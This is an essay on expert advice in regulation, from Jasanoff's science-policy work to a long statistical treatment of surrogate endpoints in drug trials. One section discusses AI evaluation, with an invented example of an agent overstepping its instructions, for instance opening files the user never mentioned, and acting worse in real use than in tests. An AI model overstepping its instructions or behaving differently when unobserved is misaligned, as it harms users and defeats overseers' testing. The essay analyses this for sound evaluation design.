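In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Jasanoff argued that people use terms such as "trans-science", "risk assessment" and "peer review" to claim the right to interpret the evidence. Outside scientists lose their claim to the final say if an agency gets a question labelled trans-scientific, and regain it if the agency's opponents get the question labelled risk assessment instead.

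The EPA stressed that its cancer principles were policy when Velsicol, which made two pesticides the agency wanted to ban, asked for the National Academy of Sciences to review them. But in the proceedings over those pesticides, the EPA asked the judge to accept the principles as facts. In 1983, the National Research Council, the academy's research arm, tried to separate science from policy more clearly. It wanted agencies to keep *risk assessment* (estimating a danger) distinct from *risk management* (deciding what to do about it). But the council conceded that policy considerations inevitably affect some of the choices in an assessment, such as how cautious to be when data are missing.

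Peer review can make a policy judgement look scientific too. In 1990 a committee of the Science Advisory Board reported on which environmental problems posed the greatest risks. Its chairs admitted that the work was more policy-oriented than usual, and the committee wrote that values would and should influence such rankings. Yet the journal *Science* headlined its article on the report "Counting on Science at EPA".

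This is a problem for Weinberg's view that scientists should say where science ends, because it lets them define their own territory. It doesn't affect his arithmetic, which a critic can redo however the question is labelled. A body that declares a question unanswerable should therefore have to publish its calculation, including how many tests an answer would require and their cost. Even a correct calculation doesn't establish who should decide or that the hearings Weinberg favoured are necessary.

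### Serviceable truth and the science court

Jasanoff's own standard for advice is *serviceable truth*, a term from her 1990 book. She restates it in *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) as knowledge that passes scientific tests of acceptability, supports a reasoned decision, and assures people exposed to the risk that the regulator has not sacrificed their interests "on the altar of an impossible scientific certainty". She thinks American law already aims at this by requiring substantial evidence from agencies instead of proof. The Alar panel's advice arguably met the scientific condition but gave people who ate apples no such assurance.

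Jasanoff's approach puts her at odds with supporters of a *science court*, in which scientists acting as judges would hear opposing experts and rule on the disputed facts, leaving policy to officials. Weinberg's adversary hearings are similar. Jasanoff objects that hearings give each side a reason to pick apart the other's evidence, which is easy to do because regulatory science depends on many small judgements. The two sides then end up further apart. She also thinks the hardest disputes mix facts with values, so a court's ruling on the facts alone may be of little use to the agency.

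The FDA tried something similar for the sweetener aspartame. Three scientists sat as judges, and other scientists gave evidence and asked all the questions. The board was fairly good at identifying where the experts disagreed. It concluded that aspartame needed more testing for brain tumours, but the FDA overrode it and approved the sweetener for some uses without waiting for those tests. In the early 1980s the EPA used a so-called science court to support its claim that formaldehyde posed no significant cancer risk to humans. Industry experts and agency staff made up most of that panel, and its findings convinced hardly anyone outside.

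Neither case was a fair test of the science court. One panel was full of industry experts, which would discredit any procedure. In the aspartame hearing, nobody argued for a particular policy, and some observers thought it was more like a seminar than a court. The hearing did achieve one of Weinberg's aims, exposing the limits of what the experts knew. Jasanoff's evidence is stronger against using a science court to end a dispute than against using one to find out what the dispute is about.

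### Can a settled answer be wrong?

Formaldehyde came up again a few years later. Industry scientists had measured how much of it reached the DNA in rats' noses. At 2 parts per million, the amount was about a quarter of what a straight line from higher doses would predict, which suggested that low doses posed less risk to people than the EPA assumed. The EPA thought the finding too new to use. Its Science Advisory Board wanted better support for that position, so the agency convened an expert panel, which called the research an "important first step" that needed further validation. Jasanoff treats this as a success because the panel's judgement allowed the EPA to close the debate.

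But she doesn't show that the panel was right. She also judges the sulfite panel a success partly because the ban met little objection, and people can fail to object to a mistake. Her definition of serviceable truths in *Back from the Brink*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, strengthens this worry because it refers to "enough buy-in from both science and society". John Abraham, another scholar whom Nerlich quotes, accepts that social and political factors heavily influence regulatory science but denies that it is "simply politics by another name". If he is right, we should be able to ask whether a committee got the facts wrong even when everyone was satisfied.

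Agencies need advisers because they can't look up the right answer, so nobody can check the advice against it on the day of the decision. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, writes that assessments of complex risks typically have no single correct outcome on which everyone agrees. Some of the questions a committee settles also have no factual answer, such as how much inconvenience restaurants should bear to protect people with asthma. For those questions, a fair hearing may be the most we can ask for.

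I find no such excuse for the facts in the long run.

 

Whether formaldehyde causes cancer in people is a factual question, and in 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that it does. That conclusion supports the EPA's general caution but doesn't settle the point in dispute, which was how quickly the risk falls at low doses. A committee can prepare for later evidence by recording its factual judgements as forecasts, separately from its value judgements, and setting a date to check them. If Jasanoff is right that scientists don't go on to test regulatory findings, regulators need this more than researchers do.

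### Who chooses the test and the pass mark for AI

The European Union now has an expert committee for AI, the AI Act Scientific Panel. Its independent experts took up their posts in June 2026 and advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed to the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. In November 2026, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations.

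Suppose the AI Office asks such a panel whether an AI agent oversteps its instructions in more than 1% of tasks, the most allowed. (All numbers here are invented.) The agent oversteps in 15 of 3,000 test tasks, or 0.5%. Allowing for chance, the panel can be 95% confident that the true rate on tasks like these is below about 0.8%, so the agent passes. But an agent may behave worse in real use than in tests. If the panel doubles the 0.8% to allow for this, the result is above the limit and the agent fails. The panel must also decide what counts as overstepping. In another 45 tasks, the agent opened a file the user never mentioned. If the panel counts those tasks too, the test rate rises to 2% and the agent fails.

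Experts can inform each of these choices. They know, for instance, that OpenAI's simulation of real use once underestimated a rate 21-fold, so doubling may not be enough. But the size of the margin also depends on how much protection people want and what they would give up for it, as it does with clean air. The 1% limit depends on how the harm from an overstep compares with the benefit of having the agent. Defining "overstepping" is the AI equivalent of defining "adverse health effect".

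The EU has a separate Advisory Forum for interested parties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one co-chair represents commercial views and the other non-commercial ones. The separation keeps the scientists' role distinct, as Jasanoff recommends. The danger is that the panel will set a margin because it looks technical, and people outside will learn of it only afterwards. The panel could follow the sulfite example by drafting its choice of test, definition, limit and margin, and hearing objections to each before giving its advice.

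In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff (2020) wants governments to explain who produced the facts they rely on, which concerns prompted the work, and what chance people had to debate it. People also need the means to use that information. American law opens advisory committee meetings to the public, but disclosure can achieve little by itself. For example, US law makes factories report their toxic emissions, yet ordinary residents could not interpret the figures without help from specialist organisations (Jasanoff, 2006, *Transparency in Public Science*).

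Outside specialists who want to challenge an AI evaluation need the test records and access to the model, as well as the score. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that such evaluators should have. The White House had not published its framework for testing frontier models weeks after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If a result remains in dispute, governments and developers could jointly pay an independent institute to repeat the test, as the EPA and the car industry did for carbon monoxide.

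## Surrogate endpoints and how they fail

In the formaldehyde dispute, scientists had measured how much of the chemical reached the DNA of rats, but the EPA needed to know how many people would get cancer. Drug regulators often face this kind of gap and have formal terms for it. A *clinical endpoint* directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, and a *surrogate endpoint* is a substitute for it, as blood pressure is for strokes. An AI evaluation is a similar substitute when a developer uses it to predict harm.

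Surrogates make trials much smaller and shorter. Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke during a trial and a drug would prevent a fifth of those strokes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need about 18,000 patients in each group. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients typically vary by 15, researchers can detect that within weeks with about 150 patients per group. These figures are invented, but the ratio is realistic. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate.

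Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, warn that the small, short trials that surrogate endpoints allow provide little information about a treatment's harms. They advise researchers to record the outcomes that matter to patients even when the trial is too small to support conclusions about them.

### Three grades of support

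The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and it can support accelerated approval, which requires later confirmation. The FDA includes amyloid plaque removal in Alzheimer's patients in this class. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Lowering LDL cholesterol is validated for preventing heart attacks and strokes, so a company can get full approval for a drug that lowers it without counting heart attacks or strokes in its trials.

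The six-minute walk test, which records how far a patient can walk in that time, lacks such support. Companies use it in trials for high blood pressure in the lungs and several rare diseases, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that studies have not established that it explains clinical outcomes. Walking further may well be a benefit in itself, but the missing evidence matters when a company uses the distance to predict something else, such as longer survival.

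A grade therefore applies to a particular use of a measure. In the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, bone density is acceptable for testing an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Even LDL cholesterol can mislead when a drug works in a new way. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about a quarter, yet Pfizer stopped the main trial in 2006 because more patients had died on the drug than in the comparison group.

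### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose that 8% of heart patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of those without. If scarring in the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, a drug that stops the beats but doesn't treat the scarring will leave the death rate at 8% rather than lowering it to 2%.

We can write the effect of a treatment on the risk of death as

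change in risk = c × S + d

Here S is how much the treatment changes the surrogate, c is how much each unit of that change itself alters the risk, and d is the treatment's effect on the risk by every other route. A trial that uses a surrogate measures only S. Anyone who relies on the result has to get c from earlier evidence and assume that d is small.

In a 1996 paper that is still the standard account of the problem, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described the causal patterns that make this reasoning fail. The surrogate may be off the causal path, like the extra beats in the example, in which case c is zero. Or it may lie on only one of several paths from the disease to death, so that treating it helps, but less than the correlation suggests.

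A treatment can also act by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so a trial that relies on the surrogate may miss a real benefit. For example, beta blockers help people live longer after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to any effect on extra beats, as Maloney (1989) noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A regulator who judged them by extra beats alone could have made a wrong hold. The most dangerous pattern is a harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The surrogate improves as hoped, but d is large and the patient is worse off.

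More data on untreated patients won't fix this, because such data contain no information about d and can't separate c from the effect of a common cause. Validating a surrogate therefore usually calls for several randomised trials showing that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, *Validated Surrogate Endpoint*, 2016).

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

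Doctors in the 1980s had good reasons to believe that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably from a disturbed rhythm. Survivors with premature beats, which are extra contractions of the heart's lower chambers, had about four times the death rate of those without.

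Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed premature beats very well. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors were also using them widely to suppress benign premature beats. Earlier trials of similar drugs had not shown that they reduced deaths, but most of these trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats, so they were easy to discount.

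The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test whether suppressing premature heartbeats with these drugs reduced deaths. Its pilot study of 500 patients confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats but was too small to measure deaths. The institute began the full trial in June 1987 and planned to enrol 4,400 heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

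Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators kept only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, then randomly assigned each to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main comparison had therefore already responded to it on the surrogate endpoint, so the trial was well suited to detect a survival benefit from suppressing the beats.

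The investigators had planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit. The independent board that monitored the results added a threshold for harm but did not expect to need it, as DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups labeled "Drug X" and "Drug Y". It thought the numbers were too small to act on and chose not to learn which group was which.

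The gap continued to grow, and the board unblinded itself the following March. By its April meeting, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs. The final count, which includes people whom doctors revived after their hearts stopped, was as follows:

| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
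|---|---|---|
| From a disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |
| Revived (included in the total) | 7 | 1 |

The real harm may have been greater. The trial had no placebo group while the investigators were trying out the drugs, so it could not show whether the first doses killed people, and anyone who died then was left out of the comparison. When the trial continued with moricizine alone, the investigators added a placebo group for those first two weeks, and there were 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo. Over the longer term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The board ended the moricizine part of the trial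 early too, in 1991.

CAST showed that suppressing premature beats with these drugs does not predict survival, but it didn't establish why. The beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, or suppressing them may help a little while the drugs do greater damage in other ways. Patients on the drugs had 17 deaths and cardiac arrests from heart problems other than arrhythmia, against 5 on placebo, which suggests that the drugs did more than disturb the rhythm. The distinction hardly matters for deciding whether to prescribe them, since under either explanation the drugs suppressed the beats but did more harm than good.

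The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news came out. We don't know how many of them resembled the trial's patients, but for every 10,000 who did, the interim results imply about 470 extra deaths in ten months.

The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to use the drugs only for immediately life-threatening rhythms. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times* before any scientific report was available, and many doctors were angry that their patients knew as much as they did. Maloney reports the officials' view that informing doctors first would have taken months, and that patients might have died as a result.

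The result later led the FDA to put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on flecainide. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the finding too broadly, avoiding the drug in heart conditions that the trial had not studied. If so, the trial exposed one unsupported inference but led doctors to make another, and some patients have missed a treatment that might have helped them.

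### A surrogate that worked

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a far better surrogate. The virus causes the disease, and antiviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so c in the equation is large and most of the benefit passes through S. Trials supported this. In the ACTG 320 trial, reported in 1997, adding a third drug, indinavir, to two older ones lowered viral load further and cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%.

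The FDA now accepts an undetectable viral load as grounds for full approval. For patients who have already had many treatments, it accepts a drop in viral load of at least two-thirds (more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale). Companies can measure either result long before they could count deaths.

Even in HIV, a plausible mechanism was not enough to make a surrogate endpoint reliable. Researchers had earlier relied on the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, compared people who started the drug zidovudine immediately with people who started it later. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts but did not improve survival over three years. The loss of CD4 cells is also on the path from infection to death, but a modest, temporary rise in their number brought little benefit. Viral load doesn't measure side effects, so researchers have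 to look for those separately.

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate without such trials when it is very close to the disease. In hepatitis C, patients with no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment are considered cured, and the FDA accepted this measure based on observational studies. Premature heartbeats must have looked nearly as close to sudden death in 1985, so there is reason to be strict about what counts as close.

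### How many surrogates have strong evidence?

For chronic diseases other than cancer, the best evidence is *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach et al., 2024). The researchers took 37 surrogates from the FDA's table, covering 32 diseases. For each surrogate, they searched for meta-analyses (pooled results from many trials) that compared treatment effects on the surrogate with effects on clinical outcomes. They found none for 22 surrogates and at least one for each of the other 15, but few of these meta-analyses reported a strong association.

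For most of these surrogates, nobody has published a meta-analysis, the kind of evidence that would have exposed the mistake about premature beats. The lack of one doesn't make a surrogate bad. A rare disease may have had too few trials to pool, and some measures are so close to the disease that nobody has thought a meta-analysis necessary.

Regulators often approve cancer drugs for shrinking tumours or delaying their growth, which are surrogates for longer survival. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, found the use of such surrogates widespread and increasing. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* covers 73 approved uses with no documented gain in survival. For 35 of them, the researchers found no published study of how well the surrogate correlates with survival. Among the other 38, the correlation was high for 10, moderate for 7 and low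 for 21.

These 73 uses are a skewed sample, because the researchers excluded drugs known to extend life. Still, a high correlation did not guarantee a survival gain, since it supported 6 of the 34 uses for which trials had looked for one and found none.

Repeated use can make a surrogate look better established than it is. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) gives the example of tumour shrinkage in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. The FDA first accepted it as a basis for approving a drug in 2006, and did so again for other drugs in 2013 and 2017. Each approval sets a precedent, but it adds to the evidence for the surrogate only if someone later checks whether patients lived longer.

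The FDA's table gives little help in telling strong surrogates from weak ones. It shows which type of approval each surrogate can support, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that it omits the strength of the evidence and that companies treat a listing as a sign of acceptance anyway. The table also leaves out surrogates that later trials discredited. That is sensible in a guide for companies planning new trials, but it means readers can't use the table to work out how often the FDA's past choices were wrong.

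Bodies that decide which drugs to fund have the same problem. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. The appraisals reported a measure of association for only 6 of 37 proposed surrogates. One appraisal used the absence of remaining cancer in tissue removed at surgery as a surrogate, on the grounds that patients who achieved it lived longer than those who did not. That difference does not show that a treatment that improves the surrogate will extend survival. Heart-attack survivors with few premature beats also lived longer than those with many, yet some drugs that suppressed the beats increased deaths.

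## Statistical tests for a surrogate

Since the late 1980s, statisticians have tried to specify what evidence regulators should require before trusting a surrogate, so that they do not rely on another one as misleading as premature heartbeats. They have proposed dozens of measures, and they developed most of the later ones because the earlier ones were too hard to satisfy or estimate.

All of them use the same three quantities. Z is the treatment that a trial assigns to a patient, 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo. S is the patient's result on the surrogate, and T is the outcome that matters, such as a stroke. (S now means the reading itself, whereas in the last section's equation it was the change that a treatment made to the reading.)

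### Prentice's criterion

The first formal standard came from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He wanted to reserve the word "surrogate" for a measure that can replace the true outcome in a statistical test. If a trial finds no effect of the treatment on S, researchers should be entitled to conclude that it has no effect on T either, and the same should hold when the trial does find an effect. His main requirement was

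P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know a patient's S, we learn nothing more about T from knowing which treatment the patient had.

Suppose half of untreated patients have high blood pressure after a year, compared with a quarter of those on a drug. In both groups, 8% of patients with high pressure and 2% of those with normal pressure have a stroke. The overall stroke rate is then 5% without the drug and 3.5% with it. Prentice's requirement holds because the whole difference comes from the change in blood pressure. If 3% of the treated patients with normal pressure had strokes instead of 2%, the requirement would fail, because the drug would seem to affect strokes in a way that blood pressure doesn't capture.

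The requirement works because the stroke rate in each group is an average of the risks at each level of S, weighted by the number of patients at that level. When the risk at each level is the same in both groups, a drug can change the average only by changing the weights, so a drug that affects T must also affect S. An effect on S implies an effect on T only if S is also related to T and the drug's effects on S do not cancel out, as they would if it moved some patients to a safer level and others to a more dangerous one.

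A measure can pass this test for one treatment and fail it for another. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs, but was unlikely to in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Records of how much people smoke might be enough to compare two anti-smoking programmes, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent lung cancer.

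The requirement is also very strict. Prentice's colleagues wanted a definition of "advanced" breast cancer that could replace deaths as the outcome in mammography trials. The definition had to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from the disease, whether or not they had been screened. It also had to be narrow enough that screening made no difference to the death rate of women inside it. Broadening the definition makes this second condition harder to meet.

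Even if a surrogate meets the requirement, researchers can't show that it does. They would adjust for S and hope to find no remaining treatment effect, but in a small trial they will often find none simply because the trial is small. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, conclude that the criteria can identify a bad surrogate with enough data but can never validate a good one.

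### The proportion of the effect explained

An obvious next step was to ask how much of the effect goes through the surrogate. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the treatment's effect on T twice, once as it stands and once after adjusting for S. The proportion explained is then

PE = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

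If nothing is left of the effect after adjustment, PE is 1. If adjustment makes no difference, PE is 0.

The researchers tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the placebo group had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of the men on the drug. The drug's effect was −0.261 on the log-odds scale. It shrank to −0.131 after the researchers adjusted for each man's cholesterol level at one year, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit.

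But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate of a half ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The data were compatible with cholesterol explaining anything from 7% of the effect to all of it, and values above 100% are meaningless as proportions. The interval is so wide because PE divides one uncertain number by another, and the denominator, the unadjusted effect, was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that it should be at least four times its standard error. For a drug as effective as cholestyramine, a trial that precise would need about 13,000 men. It would have a roughly 90% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only about a 25% chance of showing that it explains three-quarters.

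PE can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 even without sampling error, because it isn't a true proportion. Suppose a drug's unadjusted effect is −0.2, a benefit. If adjusting for S turns this into a harm of +0.1, because the drug also does damage by another route, PE is 1.5. If adjustment increases the benefit to −0.3, PE is −0.5.

In 1998, Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two simpler quantities. One is the association between S and T among patients on the same treatment. The other, the *relative effect*, is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and prevents 8 strokes per 1,000 patients. A drug that lowers it by 5 points would prevent 4 if its relative effect were the same, but a single trial provides no evidence that the relative effect is the same for other drugs.

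### Comparing effects across trials

To find out whether the ratio holds, researchers need several trials that measured both S and T. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) introduced a method that uses such trials to measure surrogacy at two levels.

*Individual-level* surrogacy is the association between S and T in patients, after adjusting for treatment. It helps a doctor estimate a patient's prognosis. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that, across many trials, the treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on T. A regulator needs trial-level surrogacy to judge a new drug from its effect on S.

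Write α for a trial's effect on S and β for its effect on T. The simplest version of the method fits a straight line through the trials:

β = a + bα + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every trial falls exactly on the line and 0 if α does not help predict β.

Here are six invented trials of blood-pressure drugs:

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (α) | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients (β) | Prediction from the line |
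|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| F | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The best-fitting line is β = α − 1. Four trials miss it by 2 strokes each, so the squared errors add up to 16. The squared differences between the trials' results and their average of 6 add up to 86. R² is therefore 1 − 16/86, or 0.81. (This treats each trial's result as exact. Real analyses also have to allow for the sampling error in every α and β.)

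A surrogate can be strongly associated with the outcome among patients but only weakly across trials. In breast cancer, doctors sometimes give drugs before surgery and then check whether any cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. Finding none is called a pathological complete response, the surrogate that one of the NICE appraisals in the last section relied on. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had a complete response later had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of those who didn't. But a drug's effect on complete responses was almost no guide to its effect on later events, with a trial-level R² of 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

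Part of the explanation may be that some patients have less dangerous cancers, which respond to drugs and are less likely to return. Doctors may also react to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. A drug that produces fewer complete responses can then end up with the same survival as one that produces more, even when the surrogate lies on the causal path.

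Critics of the 12-trial analysis objected that the trials were few, compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true R² is close to zero. Some critics also argued that the association in individual patients was enough to justify using the surrogate, but that doesn't follow, however poor the trial-level data are.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, did much better. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein, its trial-level R² for predicting effects on overall survival was 0.85. The analysis left out one outlying trial. A fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, and a fifth die within about 13 years, so a trial using this surrogate could finish in roughly half the time.

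A high trial-level R² is useful for prediction whether or not the surrogate is on the causal path, as Buyse and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper. The method doesn't show that S causes T, so it establishes less than Prentice's criterion and is much easier to apply.

### The surrogate threshold effect

No real surrogate reaches an R² of 1, so it isn't obvious how high R² ought to be. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, credit another objection to Gail and colleagues. A company that counts strokes directly can make its estimate as precise as it likes by enrolling more patients. If it predicts strokes from blood pressure instead, some uncertainty will remain however large the trial is, because drugs with the same effect on blood pressure don't all prevent the same number of strokes.

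Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure in the surrogate's own units. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on S that predicts a non-zero effect on T. To find it, researchers draw a 95% prediction interval, the range where a new trial's result should fall, around the regression line. The threshold is the effect on S at which the lower edge of the interval crosses zero.

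For the six invented trials, the lower edge for a new drug that lowers blood pressure by α points is

(α − 1) − 2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/6 + (α − 7)²/70)

The 2 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, √(16/4), where 4 is the number of trials minus the two quantities estimated to fit the line, its slope and intercept. The 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval with so little data. Inside the square root, 7 is the average fall in blood pressure, and 70 is the sum of the squared differences from that average. The expression reaches zero when α is 7, so the threshold is a fall of 7 points.

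A new drug that lowers blood pressure by 9 points passes, because the line predicts that it will prevent 8 strokes per 1,000 patients, with an interval from about 2 to 14. A drug that lowers it by 3 points fails. Its predicted benefit is 2 strokes prevented per 1,000, but the interval runs from 5 extra strokes to 9 prevented. A regulator who looked only at the R² of 0.81 might have accepted both drugs. The regulator should also allow for error in the new drug's own trial, for example by requiring that the low end of the interval for its effect on blood pressure be above 7 points.

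Both measures depend heavily on which trials exist. If we drop trials A and F, which had the smallest and largest effects on blood pressure, R² falls from 0.81 to 0.45. There is then no threshold, because the lower edge of the interval stays below zero however much a drug lowers blood pressure. The relationship between blood pressure and strokes hasn't changed, but four trials of similar drugs aren't enough to reveal it.

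This may also matter for real blood-pressure drugs. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention* applied both measures to published trials and reported that the trial-level association for systolic pressure "may be considered low". It also found that the threshold effect was more robust to measurement error than R².

### Patients whose surrogate would not change

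Prentice's criterion and PE both compare treated and untreated patients who have the same S. Those patients may differ in other ways, and a larger trial doesn't fix this. An untreated patient with normal blood pressure probably always had it, while a treated patient may have needed the drug to reach it, after years of damage to the arteries. The treated patients could therefore have more strokes at the same pressure, even if the drug works only by lowering it.

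In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed *principal stratification* to avoid this. Each patient has two potential readings, S(0) without the drug and S(1) with it. Researchers would group patients by the pair of readings and compare treatments only within a group. Since the drug can't alter which pair a patient has, the comparison is as fair as the original randomisation. S is a *principal surrogate* if the drug has no effect on T among patients whose S would be the same either way:

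P(T(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

Here T(1) and T(0) are the patient's outcomes with and without the drug. Frangakis and Rubin also required S to predict T well in later studies that measure only S.

Nobody sees both readings for the same patient, so researchers have to infer each patient's group from assumptions they can't fully check in the trial. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on this problem, refers in its full title to "the inherent difficulty of finding surrogate endpoints". Principal stratification clearly defines a causal surrogate, but a regulator working from ordinary trial reports will find the trial-level R² much easier to calculate.

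### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve S, and a better S can go with a better T, while the treatment makes T worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and the heart-rhythm drugs are the standard example. It is easy to produce with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 patients take a placebo, another 1,000 take a drug, and each has either a good or a bad reading on the surrogate:

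| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good reading | 400, of whom 20 die (5%) | 800, of whom 80 die (10%) |
| Patients with a bad reading | 600, of whom 90 die (15%) | 200, of whom 40 die (20%) |
| Total deaths | 110 | 120 |

The drug doubles the number of patients with good readings. In both groups, patients with good readings are much less likely to die than those with bad ones. Suppose this difference is causal, so that correcting a bad reading cuts the risk of death by 10 percentage points. The drug corrects 400 readings and so prevents 40 deaths. But it also raises every treated patient's risk by 5 percentage points in some other way, which causes 50 deaths.

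The problem is clear from this table. The surrogate fails Prentice's requirement because, among patients with good readings, 5% of those on placebo die and 10% of those on the drug do. PE is −4, because the drug adds 1 percentage point to the risk of death before adjustment and 5 points after it. But researchers can fill in the table only after counting the deaths, and they use a surrogate to avoid that wait.

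The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions to ask in advance, which MacCormick and colleagues set out. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the table. Another is whether something else might explain the association between S and T. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a simple formula for this case. Let X be a trait, such as good general health, that half of people have and that raises both S and T by k. The treatment raises S by 1 and lowers T by 1 in everybody, and high values of both are good. With some random noise added to each, the correlation between S and T is

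(k² − 1) / (k² + 5)

When k is 20, the correlation is 0.985, and the treatment still harms every patient who takes it.

VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the same people for whom the surrogate matters. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 patients have a bad reading that the drug corrects, but the correction raises their risk of death from 10% to 12%. The drug has no effect on the other 400, of whom 200 have good readings and a 5% risk of death, and 200 have bad readings and a 30% risk. Without the drug, 5% of patients with good readings die, compared with 15% of those with bad ones. The drug raises the number of good readings from 200 to 800, but deaths rise from 130 to 142. The drug affects deaths only through the surrogate, but the patients whose readings it corrects are harmed by the correction.

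These questions call for medical judgement, and a "probably not" to all three is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. No statistical criterion replaces them. MacCormick and colleagues note that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criteria and still produce the paradox. His criteria ensure that an effect on T will show up in S, but not that an improvement in S means an improvement in T. For example, if both very low and very high readings are dangerous, a drug could improve the average reading while giving more patients dangerous readings.

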